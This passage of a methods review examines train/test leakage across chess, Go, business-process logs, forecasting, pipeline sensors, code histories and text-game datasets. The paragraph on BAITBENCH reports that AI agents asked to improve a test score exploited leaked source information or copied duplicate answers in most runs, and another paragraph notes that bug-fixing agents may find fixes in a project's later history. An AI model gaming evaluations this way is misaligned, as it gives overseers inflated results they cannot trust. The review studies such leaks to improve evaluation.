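Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, compared this with a row-level split. Their models estimate how much a piece is worth in a particular position. The correct answer comes from the chess program Stockfish, which evaluates the position with and without the piece:

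$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x),$$

where $E(P)$ is the evaluation of position $P$ and $P \setminus x$ is the same position without piece $x$. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn. Each row of data is one piece in one position, so a row-level split usually puts the same board in both the training and validation sets, with different pieces to evaluate.

The simplest models received only the piece's type, colour and square. Nine larger ones, which the paper calls MLP+CNN models, also received a summary of the whole board from a second neural network. Only these larger models could benefit from having trained on a board before.

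Validation errors were slightly smaller with the match-level split than with the row-level split, whereas they should have been larger if the row-level split had inflated the scores. Tang and colleagues report a difference of about 2 centipawns, and the average error across the nine models in their results fell by 1.5, from 125.0 to 123.5. Training error rose for seven of the nine, and the average gap between training and validation error shrank from 23.8 to 18.7 centipawns. This suggests that the models memorised less with the match-level split, although the extra memorisation under the row-level split had not improved their validation scores.

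Seeing a board in training does not by itself reveal the test answer, because each row is about a different piece. But the same piece may have a similar value one move earlier, so a row-level split could still have raised scores.

The comparison is too weak to settle the matter. The two splits used different validation positions, and the error of the simplest models, which never receive the board, also changed by up to 1 centipawn. The two splits may not have been tested on the same matches either. The paper presents both sets of results as coming from matches played by Magnus Carlsen, but the row-level figures are identical to those it gives elsewhere for a different collection of grandmaster matches from 2023.

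Even after splitting by match, 6% to 8% of validation positions in the final datasets also appear in training, because different matches often begin with the same opening moves.

### Memorising who won

A shared label is a much bigger problem when it stays the same throughout a game. For example, the value network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, takes a board position and predicts who will win.

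Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained this network on complete human games from the KGS server. Successive positions differed by one stone but shared the same target, the outcome of the game. The network memorised the outcomes of individual games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 at best on the test set.

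To prevent this, the team generated a new dataset of 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program had played against itself. The errors were then 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. Because the new games were played by a program instead of humans, taking one position per game may not fully explain the lower test error. The gap between training and test error also nearly disappeared, which is better evidence that the network had stopped memorising.

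In the dialogue study's terms, every position after the first is a continuation, because the result of the match does not change. Copying the result from a neighbouring position is always right because there are no transitions. A row-level split would therefore have been especially misleading. The network could have recognised a test position as part of a match it had trained on and repeated the result, and the test error might have been almost as low as the training error.

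Silver and colleagues describe the actual KGS test set as the first million of 29.4 million positions, which is roughly 5,400 matches at about 184 positions each. If the positions were in match order, at most one match was on both sides of the split. The paper gives this split for the network that predicts moves, and the value network probably used the same one. Because almost all the test matches were new, the test error revealed the memorisation.

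The move-predicting network, trained on the same human matches, showed a much smaller gap between training and test results. Its best version chose the human player's move in 60.4% of training positions and 57.0% of test positions. The right move usually changes from one position to the next, so recognising the match helps less in predicting moves than in predicting the winner.

According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), using one network for both moves and outcomes and giving outcome errors a low weight in training instead helped a later version of the program avoid the overfitting.

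Developers of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learns by playing itself, met the same problem in 2018. Its playing strength began to fall, and Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) gives overfitting as the main cause. Training used each position about 14 times on average. When the developers reduced the weight given to errors in predicting game outcomes, the program's strength immediately began to rise again. They had also been discussing whether the test and training data were properly separate, and in May they made plans to separate them.

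By July the project had a separate test set, which *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems* used to examine a new training run. The gap between training and test error opened near the start of the run, while the program was still getting stronger, so the gap did not show in its playing strength. Dubslow thought one sample per match would be ideal but too slow, and suggested using about one sample for every two positions.

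## Has the same leak been found in other kinds of sequence data?

Researchers have found similar leaks in business-process records, weather forecasting, industrial sensor data and software histories. Forecasting is the closest match to text games, because the answer to one example can be part of another example's input. In the other fields, training and test samples have identical inputs or come from the same source. The measured effects range from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points of accuracy.

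### Business processes

Many organisations keep a computer record of each step in handling a help-desk ticket, travel permit or payment request. An event log collects these records for one process. In the terms used for games, the process is an environment and each case, such as one ticket, is a trajectory. Models learn to predict the next step, called an activity, from the sequence of activities so far, called a prefix. A case with $n$ activities gives $n-1$ samples:

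$$\langle a_1\rangle \rightarrow a_2,\quad \langle a_1,a_2\rangle \rightarrow a_3,\quad \ldots,\quad \langle a_1,\ldots,a_{n-1}\rangle \rightarrow a_n.$$

Each prefix contains the whole history of its case, so shuffling the samples would expose nearly every answer. Keeping cases whole prevents this, but Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, found that many test prefixes still match training prefixes. They split each of five commonly used logs six ways. Five of the splits put a random 80% of cases in training, and the sixth put the most recent 20% in the test set. In every log, more than 80% of the test prefixes had the same activities in the same order as a training prefix. The figure was close to 100% in two logs, Helpdesk and MobIS.

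A trajectory-level split doesn't help here because different cases follow the same path, as if thousands of people had played one short game with few choices. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) describes a log of payment requests whose 30,153 prefixes include only 245 distinct ones, so each occurs 123 times on average. A case can contain a given prefix only once, so the copies all come from different cases. A common prefix is therefore almost certain to have a copy in the training set.

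Abb and colleagues built a baseline to see how well a model could score by lookup alone. It finds the test prefix in the training data and returns the activity that most often came next. If the prefix is new, it predicts from the last activity alone. The baseline matched the accuracy of a neural network called MPPN on the Helpdesk and MobIS logs and was a few percentage points behind on the others. The network also receives details such as who carried out each step, which may explain its lead.

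A duplicate prefix does not always reveal the right answer, since two cases can begin identically and then diverge. The researchers therefore calculated the best accuracy possible from the activity sequence alone by always choosing the most common continuation in the test set. On Helpdesk, this limit is below 80%, even though nearly every test prefix also appears in training. In *Zork I*, by contrast, the leaked command is the answer to the test question.

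In a follow-up, *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (2025), Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues trained models on the older half of the cases in two logs, BPIC12 and BPIC17, and tested them on the newer half. Even with this split, 78% to 79% of test prefixes had a duplicate in training. To measure accuracy on unseen prefixes separately, they scored the same trained models on the full test set and again after removing the duplicates. The models were MPPN and an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time) that received only the activities.

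| Log and model | Accuracy, all test prefixes | Accuracy, unseen prefixes only |
|---|---|---|
| BPIC12, LSTM | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| BPIC12, MPPN | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| BPIC17, LSTM | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| BPIC17, MPPN | 91.2% | 82.7% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 11 percentage points, much less than one might expect from the amount of duplication. Some of this drop may not come from memorisation, because unseen prefixes are probably longer and more unusual, and so harder to continue. The duplicates also hid a difference between the models. On BPIC12, the LSTM led by 1.4 points on the full test set but by 9.3 points on unseen prefixes.

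Pfeiffer and colleagues could not remove duplicates from some of their artificial logs by assigning whole cases to training or test. In one process, every case begins with activities A, B, C and D, after which D may repeat many times, so the same opening appears in both sets. They split these logs by prefix instead, so that the test set contained only prefixes absent from training. This removes duplicates but reintroduces the leak seen in text games, because a training prefix such as A, B, C, D, D contains both the test prefix A, B, C, D and its next activity. The leaked answer is only part of the input, as with CALM, so the model may not benefit from it.

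Whether duplicate prefixes count as leakage depends on what the test score is meant to show. A system that predicts the next step in new payment requests will keep encountering familiar prefixes, and looking up what usually happens next is a legitimate way to handle them. Pfeiffer and colleagues acknowledge that testing only on unseen prefixes may be harder than real use. The usual score is a reasonable estimate of performance on routine cases, but poor evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

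It is also weak evidence that a complicated model is needed. Weytjens and Weber compared language models of up to 4 billion parameters with a baseline that predicts the most common successor of the last activity. With data split to prevent leakage, the language models were clearly better on only two of seven logs. The baseline ignores the rest of the prefix, so it succeeds because the processes are predictable, not because it matches whole prefixes.

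The amount of duplication also depends on how researchers build the sequences. *Working My Way Back to You* (2025) follows the work of a resource, such as an employee, rather than a case. On average, 6.36% of its test prefixes also appeared in training, but for prefixes of length 10 the share was 52%. Accuracy peaked at that length for only two of the four ways of encoding the sequences, so duplicates do not help every model equally.

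An environment-level split in this field holds out whole logs. *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* (2026) describes a model trained on 696 datasets and tested on 50 others. Activities in a new log can have names and meanings absent from all the training logs, so the model learns to predict using example sequences from the new log, which it receives as context. Such a test measures how well a model adapts to an unfamiliar process from examples, rather than how well it predicts without them.

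### Time-series forecasting

A forecasting model might use the temperatures of the last ten days to predict tomorrow's. Researchers make its training data by sliding a window along a long series. With $w$ past values as input and a forecast $h$ steps ahead, each sample is

$$(x_{t-w+1},\ldots,x_t)\rightarrow x_{t+h}.$$

With a three-day window, one sample uses days 1 to 3 to predict day 4, and the next uses days 2 to 4 to predict day 5. The first sample's answer is therefore an input to the second. With a window of $w$ days, an answer appears in the inputs of the next $w$ samples. This is the same leak as in text games, where each context contains $w$ past actions. If researchers shuffle ten-day windows and put 90% in training, practically every test answer appears in a training input.

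Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared leaky and clean versions of this procedure on 1,462 days of temperature records. For the leaky version, they cut the windows before splitting the data. For the clean version, they split first and cut windows within each part. They trained an LSTM and measured its root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of error that gives more weight to large mistakes. The table shows how much lower the RMSE was in the leaky version under a single split, with the first 80% of days in training, and under ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn.

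| Window and forecast distance | 80/20 split | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, 1 step ahead | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 7 days, 1 step ahead | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| 10 days, 1 step ahead | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 10 days, 2 steps ahead | −2.5% | 19.3% |
| 10 days, 3 steps ahead | 2.6% | 20.5% |

The 80/20 split leaks no answers in either version. All training windows start before the test windows, so their inputs and targets end before the first test answer. The differences in that column, from −2.5% to 2.6%, therefore roughly show how much results vary for other reasons.

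Ten-fold cross-validation does leak, because most test parts have later training data after them. According to the paper's methods, however, each part is a continuous block of days, so answers leak only near the end of the block. The number of exposed test windows per block is

$$w+h-1.$$

With a ten-day window and a forecast three steps ahead, this is 12 of about 145 windows, or 8%. Suppose the leak eliminated the error on all 12 and errors were otherwise of similar size. The RMSE would then fall by

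$$1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac{12}{145}}\approx 4\%.$$

Even doubling the number of affected windows, to allow for training neighbours at the start of the block, gives only about 9%. The reported figure is 20.5%, so answers leaking across the borders probably cannot explain most of it.

There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. At two steps ahead, the clean RMSE varied widely between runs (mean 2.09, standard deviation 0.47). The leaky RMSE was lower at two steps (1.68) than at one step (1.86), although forecasting further ahead should be harder. The paper's methods describe unshuffled folds, but its discussion refers to shuffled ones, which would expose far more answers. The experiment suggests that cross-validation is riskier than a single split by date, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment used only one dataset and one type of model.

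*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about continuous blocks from theory. It estimates that the effective leakage is on the order of $kH/T$, where $k$ is the number of blocks, $H$ is the span over which values depend on one another, and $T$ is the length of the series. For example, ten blocks, a ten-day span and 1,462 days of data give a leakage of about 7%. Purging the training samples next to each test block deals with this leak and has little downside when the series is long.

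Recent forecasting models can have a larger problem, because their developers train them on big collections of series that may include the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) identifies several such overlaps. On a Spanish energy dataset that was in its training data, the Chronos model had a percentage error of 4.9, which is 40% lower than the 8.1 of the best model trained in the ordinary way. In a separate benchmark, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14% on datasets without an overlap. These comparisons use different data and error measures, so they suggest that Chronos's score was inflated but don't measure by how much.

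### Sensor recordings

Researchers also cut sensor recordings into overlapping windows, but each window usually has the same label as the whole recording. If windows from one recording are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by recognising the recording.

A clear example is a study by Alquennah and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to detect physical leaks in pipelines from pressure readings and reported 100% accuracy. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this result as part of the same research programme. The experiment uses a six-metre pipe carrying air and water, with two small holes that the operators can open. The model has to tell whether neither, one or both holes are open, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

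The full dataset covers 15 flow conditions, each a different combination of air and water speed. Each sensor has one 30-second recording for each condition and answer, with two readings a second. A sliding window of ten readings turns each recording into 52 samples. The original method trained on the earlier 80% of the data and tested on the later 20%, with every flow condition in both sets. The stricter method held out each condition in turn. Because the original model also received the air and water speeds as inputs, Suleiman and colleagues tested both splits with and without those speeds.

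| | Conditions in both sets | Test condition held out |
|---|---|---|
| With air and water speeds | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Without air and water speeds | 88.4% | 59.1% |

Changing the split lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while removing the speeds lowered it by 3.5 to 4.9. With both changes, the model raised a false alarm on 34.1% of the windows with no leak and missed the leak in 10.2% of the windows with one. The result did not depend on the choice of model, as none of the nine the researchers tried exceeded 61.6%. A nearest-neighbour method did worst, at 39.4%.

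All windows from one recording have the same label, as do all positions from one game in AlphaGo's training data. No other recording has both that label and that flow condition. Recognising the recording is therefore enough to give the right answer.

The 30-point drop reflects more than memorisation, because holding out a condition removes its recording from training and also makes the model work at an unfamiliar flow speed. At two of the highest water-speed settings, accuracy was exactly 33.3%, perhaps because the readings there contain too little information that carries over from other conditions. The effects of memorisation and unfamiliar speed cannot be separated with only one recording of each condition and label. With several, researchers could hold out one recording and still train on others from the same condition. The labels add some uncertainty too, because the researchers had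 to infer the flow conditions for six of the 15 sets of readings from the downstream sensor.

They also tried a public collection of 684 sound recordings from gas pipes, where the task was to identify which of three levels the pressure was at. Accuracy was 96.8% with a random split and 35.4% when the test data came from a new combination of microphone position and background noise. This is the largest drop among these studies, but it is based on only four such combinations.

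When the data come from people, researchers have to decide whether the same person may appear in both the training and test sets. In *Emoception*, Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) predict from video of a game whether the player's excitement is rising, falling or steady. Their data include 122 players and nine games, with the video cut into overlapping six-second clips. They split the data into blocks of time and deliberately keep the same players in both sets. They argue that holding out players would test the model on unfamiliar styles of play, which it might confuse with emotion. They also report that a player's identity is a poor predictor of excitement, citing plots of how the model represents different players.

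Their first argument is a good reason to expect lower scores on new players, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the test. Xia and colleagues want a model that works for any player, including those with unfamiliar styles. A plot is also weaker evidence than a score on held-out players. Clinical researchers have had much the same dispute about testing on new patients.

### Software repositories

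In software, related changes are often spread across many files. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) studies how long individual lines survive in 120 TypeScript projects. Its models use up to 196 facts about a new line and its surroundings to rank lines by how soon they are likely to disappear or change. The score is concordance, the share of pairs ranked in the right order, so random ranking scores 0.5.

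Gurov became suspicious when a classifier reached an AUC of 0.92. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Lines from the same commit, a set of changes that a programmer saves together, were in both the training and test sets. Developers often delete such lines together, for example when they remove a feature, so a model could use the training lines from a commit to predict what would happen to its test lines.

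Splitting by file does not prevent this leak, because one commit can add lines to many files. With such a split, concordance within projects was 0.71 for predicting removal, which Gurov corrects to 0.61. Testing on lines written later, instead of splitting by file, lowered concordance by 0.11 for removal and by 0.05 to 0.06 for small local edits, whose timing depends more on the individual line. This difference fits the explanation that the inflated score came from lines that were removed together.

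The test on later lines still includes projects from the training set, so it suits a tool that will predict future code in projects it was trained on. To test a tool meant for unfamiliar projects, researchers would need to hold out whole repositories (a project's code and its history).

Bug-fixing tests leak answers more directly, because a later version of a project can contain the fix for a bug in an earlier one. A model trained on the later version may have memorised the fix, and an agent that can read the project's later history may find it during the test. Excluding the repository from training prevents the memorisation, but the agent may still find the fix unless researchers also remove the later history from its working copy.

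### What training and test samples share

Across these fields, how best to group the data depends on what the samples share. Keeping each trajectory whole prevents the leak when a text-game answer reappears in the next sample, but not when business cases have identical openings or when related lines appear in different files.

| Data | What crosses the split | What to keep together or separate | Measured change |
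|---|---|---|---|
| Text games | The answer, inside the next sample's context | Keep each playthrough together | Not yet measured |
| Forecasting | The answer, as an input in later windows | Separate blocks of time, with gaps | Error up to 20.5% lower with the leak, cause uncertain |
| Business processes | An identical prefix | Keep identical prefixes together | Accuracy 3 to 11 points lower on unseen prefixes |
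| Pipeline pressure | The recording and flow condition | Keep each flow condition together | Accuracy about 30 points lower on held-out conditions |
| Lines of code | The fate of lines added together | Test on later code | Concordance 0.11 lower for removal |

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, express the effect of a shared source in a simple equation, which they use to generate artificial data:

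$$y=\beta^\top x+b_e+\text{noise}.$$

The answer $y$ depends partly on the features $x$, with weights $\beta$ that are the same for every source. It also depends on $b_e$, a term specific to source $e$, such as one user or device, that cannot be inferred from the features. If the same source appears in both the training and test sets, a model can estimate $b_e$ from the training answers, but it cannot do this for a new source. The researchers gave such datasets to seven AI agents and asked them to improve the test score. Judges found that the agents exploited the shared source in 82.5% of runs. In a similar task with near-duplicate samples, the agents copied the duplicates' answers in 72.5% of runs.

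How much a duplicate helps also depends on the model. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) added copies of test rows to the training data in a large collection of ordinary tables. With 10% duplication, the standardised rise in AUC (the average rise divided by how much it varied between datasets) was 0.37 for naive Bayes, which cannot easily memorise single rows, and 1.11 for decision trees, which can. Ignoring time order raised AUC by an average of 0.023 on datasets that really changed over time, and by almost nothing on the others. For most of the collection, the clean comparison was itself a random split, so it could not reveal leaks between rows from the same person, device or recording.

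## How did text-game researchers divide their data, and what did it cost them?

Four papers from 2020 to 2022 tested text-game models on games that were absent from the training data. They split their data differently, and two were less strict about the data they used to make decisions during development. Holding out games reduced the training data and made the test harder, partly because many games use words that don't appear in the others. None of the four papers compared the same model on a row-level and a game-level split, so the effect of leakage on these scores is unknown.

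### Four ways of holding out games

Yao and colleagues wanted CALM to suggest commands in any game, so they removed the ClubFloyd transcripts of the 28 Jericho games they planned to test it on. This left 193,588 samples. They ordered the samples by transcript number, trained on the first 90%, and used the last 10% for validation.

Cutting an ordered list of samples once works almost like splitting by trajectory, because at most one transcript can end up on both sides. If that transcript's samples are in order of play, its earlier steps go to training and its later steps to validation. No training context can then include a validation answer, because a context contains only past actions.

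Ammanabrolu and Riedl built JerichoWorld, a dataset with 24,198 samples from 27 training games and 7,836 from nine test games. Their program followed each game's walkthrough but stopped along the way to try random valid actions, then returned to the route. Each game's samples therefore include many slight variations on the same situations, which would make splitting the data by sample instead of by game especially risky.

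Ammanabrolu and Riedl also chose not to use ClubFloyd at all, to prevent leakage from human transcripts of the test games. This excluded more data than removing only those transcripts would have. Yao and colleagues' ClubFloyd dataset has 206,286 samples when it includes the Jericho games, and leaving those games out removed about 6% of them. The full dataset has about eight times as many samples as Ammanabrolu and Riedl's own training set. However, they could have used it only for preliminary training, because it doesn't list the valid actions that their model had to predict.

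The researchers divided the data within the training games less strictly. They used a row-level split, setting aside a random 10% of the training samples, and stopped training when accuracy on those samples no longer improved. The nine test games remained separate, but the validation score measured performance on familiar games. It could have kept rising after the model had stopped improving on unfamiliar ones, so training may have gone on too long.

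Towle and Zhou first trained on ClubFloyd transcripts, excluding the Jericho games and holding out a random 10% of transcripts for validation. They then trained on walkthroughs, using 4,523 samples for training and 1,626 for testing, with the same nine test games as JerichoWorld. They count 28 walkthroughs, so presumably 19 games were left for training. They had no separate validation games, but they needed them less because they took settings such as the learning rate from earlier work instead of tuning them.

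*JECC* (2022) reverses the task by giving the model an observation and an action and having it choose what the game will print next from a list of candidates. The dataset covers 29 games, with 19 for training, five for development and five for testing. It is the only one of the four designs that separates all three sets by game. The best model chose correctly 75.5% of the time on the test games, where random guessing would score 8%.

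The same paper includes a smaller dataset, ZUCC, whose training data comes from *Zork I*, *Enchanter* and *Sorcerer*. Its development and test sets both come from *Zork III*. The two sets don't overlap, but anyone who chooses a model using the development set is choosing the one that does best on the test game.

| | Training data | Test data | Data for decisions during development |
|---|---|---|---|
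| Yao and colleagues | First 90% of ClubFloyd samples, without the test games | 28 games, which an agent plays | Last 10% of the same samples |
| Ammanabrolu and Riedl | 27 games, 24,198 samples | 9 games, 7,836 samples | Random 10% of training samples |
| Towle and Zhou | ClubFloyd without Jericho games, then 4,523 walkthrough samples | 9 games, 1,626 samples | Random 10% of ClubFloyd transcripts |
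| *JECC* | 19 games, with 2,526 walkthrough steps | 5 games, 1,146 steps | 5 games, 917 steps |

JerichoWorld and JECC have only one test game in common, *Temple*. Five of JerichoWorld's nine test games, including *Zork I* and *Deephome*, are training games in JECC, and four of JECC's five test games are training games in JerichoWorld. A model trained on both training sets would therefore have seen most of the games in each test set, even though each dataset is properly divided on its own.

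### Words that few games share

Towle and Zhou say their split creates an "increased layer of difficulty", because a model cannot learn a game's own words, such as spell names, from other games.

Their word counts give an idea of the scale. The 28 walkthroughs contain 9,623 different words, and the average game has 1,037. The average number of games in which a word appears is therefore

$$\frac{28 \times 1{,}037}{9{,}623} \approx 3.$$

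Words such as "the" and "north" presumably appear in nearly every game, so a large share of the other words must appear in only one or two games.

Hausknecht and colleagues mark the games that require actions not found in an English dictionary. Their examples include the spells Frotz and Rezrov from the *Enchanter* trilogy, whose effects players have to discover during play. A person new to the game faces the same problem but can remember what happened the last time they cast the spell. The models in these tests receive only the last three elements of the playthrough, which usually leave out any explanation the game gave earlier. The short context therefore causes part of the difficulty, and that part would remain for any model that had not trained on the game.

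Invented words are not always unique to one game. Ammanabrolu and Riedl point out that many of *Enchanter*'s spells work similarly in other fantasy games. This overlap makes a held-out game easier, but also less new.

### Recall on nine unseen games

Towle and Zhou compared CALM with a system of their own, PASA, which is designed for the mixture of good and bad play in ClubFloyd. Training has four stages:

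1. A plain encoder, of the kind that scores each valid action against the context, learns from ClubFloyd.
2. A second model, the teacher, learns from the same transcripts with an extra label on each action. It can then suggest a different action for each label.
3. The teacher trains on the walkthroughs of the training games.
4. The encoder trains on those walkthroughs too, but learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all the valid actions as well as the gold action.

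Only the encoder runs at test time, because the teacher needs the correct action to determine that action's label. In the intent version of PASA, the label is one of five kinds of action, such as moving, examining or collecting things. In the persona version, it identifies which of 375 players took the action. A third version, which learns its own eight labels, scored 54.2% overall.

The table shows recall@1 in percent. The plain encoder trained on the same data as PASA but without a teacher.

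| Game | Valid actions per step | CALM | CALM, also trained on walkthroughs | Plain encoder | PASA, persona | PASA, intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 16.9 | 30.1 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| *Deephome* | 20.4 | 44.6 | 43.1 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 36.1 |
| *Ludicorp* | 15.5 | 43.7 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| *Balances* | 24.2 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 64.8 |
| *Pentari* | 5.3 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.8 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
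| *Detective* | 8.1 | 60.8 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| *Library* | 8.6 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 30.8 |
| *Temple* | 16.1 | 31.5 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 74.6 | 79.6 |
| *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* | 34.8 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 26.2 |
| All test steps | 17.8 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 47.2 | 47.5 | 55.3 |

Random guessing among about 18 valid actions would score around 6%, so all of these models learned something that carries over to new games. Training on walkthroughs of other games also raised CALM's score from 37.1% to 41.6%. Its score rose 17.7 points on *Temple* but fell 13.7 points on *Detective*, a loss of seven of that game's 51 steps.

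Scores differed more between games than between models. The best model overall, the intent version of PASA, scored between 26.2% and 79.6% depending on the game. The scores also didn't match how hard the games are to play. Hausknecht and colleagues class *Ludicorp* as difficult for learning agents and *Library* as within their reach, yet the model's recall was 70.6% on *Ludicorp* and 30.8% on *Library*. Their classes are based partly on how rarely a game awards points, which matters much less to a model that only has to predict the next action.

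The overall score counts every step equally, so long games dominate it. *Zork I*, *Ludicorp* and *Deephome* account for about two-thirds of the test steps. If each game counted equally, the best model's score would be 51.4% instead of 55.3%. Nine games is also a small sample for estimating performance on text games in general.

### The spell in *Deephome*

The persona version of PASA was right on 5.5% of steps in *Deephome*, about as often as random guessing. Towle and Zhou looked at its predictions and found that it chose unfamiliar actions far too often, such as "say manaz" (the name of a spell) and "spells" (a command that lists the spells the player knows).

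These commands are valid for most of the game in which they occur, so a model biased toward one of them can make the same mistake hundreds of times. In a *Deephome* sample from JerichoWorld, the player stands at a secret entrance with a lantern and a written order from the king. "Say manaz" is one of only six valid actions there, along with closing the door and putting down the lantern.

Towle and Zhou suggest that the persona version overfitted because its label can take 375 values, compared with five or eight in the other versions. This can't be the whole explanation, since the plain encoder has no such label and still scored only 14.7%.

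The training method is another possible reason. The encoder learns to raise the score of the gold action and lower the scores of the alternatives it is shown. If "say manaz" is never among those alternatives, training never directly lowers its score, which could happen to be high. CALM avoided this problem and scored 44.6% on *Deephome*. It rates a command by the probability of each piece of text in it, and Towle and Zhou found that it gave much lower scores to unfamiliar actions. How much new vocabulary hurts performance therefore depends on how a model scores its options, as well as on the words themselves. *Balances* also requires nonstandard actions, but on that game the encoders did much better than CALM.

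A row-level split would probably have hidden this failure. At the same train-test ratio, about 240 of *Deephome*'s 327 steps would have gone to training. Most of them would have listed "say manaz" as a wrong answer, so the model would have had many chances to learn to avoid it. Its score would have risen even though no test answer appeared in a training context.

*Deephome* also accounts for most of the gap between the two versions of PASA. The intent version leads the persona version by 7.8 points overall, but without *Deephome* their scores would be about 60% and 58%.

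*Deephome* was difficult in JerichoWorld too. One of Ammanabrolu and Riedl's tasks was to extract facts about the game world, such as the player's location and nearby objects. Their best method recovered 32.8% of the facts exactly across the nine games, but only 4.4% in *Deephome*. That method finds answers in the observation text and does not choose between commands, so an odd spell name is unlikely to explain the low score. Something else about the game must also differ from the training games.

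### Why common commands carry over

In JerichoWorld's action task, the model has to write out all the valid actions itself rather than choose them from a list. On the nine test games, it reproduced 18.1% of the valid actions exactly, ranging from 14.7% in *Deephome* to 23.4% in *Pentari*. Ammanabrolu and Riedl report results only for unseen games, so it is unclear how much higher the score would be on training games.

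The researchers think the model first learns the commands common to all games. Going north is possible in almost every game, while hitting a monster with a sword comes up in only a handful of fantasy games. In a new game, the model therefore assigns more confidence to the common commands and misses the specific ones.

Commands to move or examine something make up half of the ClubFloyd samples that Towle and Zhou used for training. Yao and colleagues found that CALM's ten most likely suggestions are usually simple commands, such as going east or picking something up, and that more complex ones appear further down the list. The agent playing the games often needed the less common commands. It averaged 5.6% of the maximum score across the 28 games when it chose from CALM's top ten suggestions, and 9.6% when it chose from the top 20.

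In Ammanabrolu and Riedl's results, the model tended to reproduce a smaller share of the valid actions in games that had more of them, with a correlation of about −0.6 across the nine games. *Pentari* has the fewest valid actions, at 3.7 per situation, and the best score. This is evidence against their further suggestion that test games with fewer valid actions per step are harder because a larger share of their commands are uncommon.

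A likely reason is that long lists contain many strange combinations of objects. In the *Zork I* living room, the valid actions include throwing a clove of garlic at an egg. The game accepts the command, but a model has little basis for predicting it. *Library* is an exception, with only 4.6 valid actions per situation but one of the lowest scores, 15.1%.

### Adding transcripts of the test games

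Yao and colleagues tested what happens when a language model trains on transcripts of the test games. They trained a second version of CALM on data that included eight ClubFloyd transcripts of Jericho games, then compared how well an agent played the 28 games with each version.

The agent has two parts. CALM suggests 30 commands at each point, and a second model learns by trial and error which one to choose. The second model practices for a million steps in the same game on which the agent is scored. In the standard experiment, CALM is not trained on that game, so the result shows how useful its suggestions are in an unfamiliar game, but not how well the whole agent would play one without practice.

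Adding the transcripts raised the average score from 9.4% of the maximum to 10.9%. Extra data alone probably doesn't explain this gain, because the added transcripts enlarged the dataset by only about 7%, while going from half of the ClubFloyd transcripts to all of them raised the score by just 1.0 percentage point. This comparison is rough because the version that used half the transcripts ran only once per game.

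The researchers reported that the improvement was concentrated in games whose transcripts they had not added, which they called counter-intuitive. Without transcripts in the new data, *Temple* went from 0 to 3.5 points out of 35 and *Deephome* from 1 to 7 out of 300. *9:05* and *The Moonlit Tower* had transcripts, but their scores stayed at zero. If the improvement came from familiarity with particular games, it should have been concentrated in the games with added transcripts.

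The scores for individual games complicate this account. *Snack Time!* gained the most as a share of the maximum score, rising from 19.4 to 31.8 points out of 50. ClubFloyd played this game in April 2009, according to IFWiki's *ClubFloyd/Games played in 2007 to 2010*, so its transcript was probably among those added. The game accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 percentage points by which the average rose. The size of its gain is uncertain, because its scores across the five runs with the added transcripts had a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

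The lack of improvement in *9:05* and *The Moonlit Tower* is weak evidence that the transcripts made no difference there. Each game awards a single point, at the end, and their walkthroughs take 22 and 59 steps. CALM could have made much better suggestions without the agent reaching the end. The gains in *Temple* and *Deephome* show that scores can rise without a transcript of the game. Scores in *Balances* fell from 9.2 to 4.1 points out of 51, so retraining CALM on slightly different data can also make an agent worse.

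The experiment therefore does not show how much adding a game's transcripts inflated the score on that game. It also does not test Towle and Zhou's concern that a model may predict a recorded action better after training on a context that contains it. CALM trained on other people's playthroughs of the test games, which contain many mistakes, and the experiment measured the agent's score in play.

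These results are now mainly of historical interest. CALM has 117 million parameters and the encoder 66 million, which is tiny by current standards.

### What a row-level split would have scored

Towle and Zhou based their decision to hold out games on the structure of the data, not on a measured effect. In the dialogue experiments, leaked neighbours raised some scores and lowered others, so a random split might not have raised Towle and Zhou's scores by much.

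Their validation results on ClubFloyd do not supply the missing evidence. The plain encoder picked the player's command 53.3% of the time on held-out ClubFloyd transcripts, and the gold action 47.2% of the time on walkthroughs of unseen games. But on ClubFloyd it chose from ten commands, nine of them taken at random from elsewhere in the data. Many of those nine would make no sense in the situation, so they are easier to rule out than a game's own valid actions.

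If PASA scored higher on a row-level split than its 55.3% on unseen games, some of the difference could come from exposed answers and some from learning to ignore "say manaz". Learning to ignore that command is a problem only when the claim is about new games.

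## How far do agents' scores fall on websites, apps and games they were not trained on, and why?

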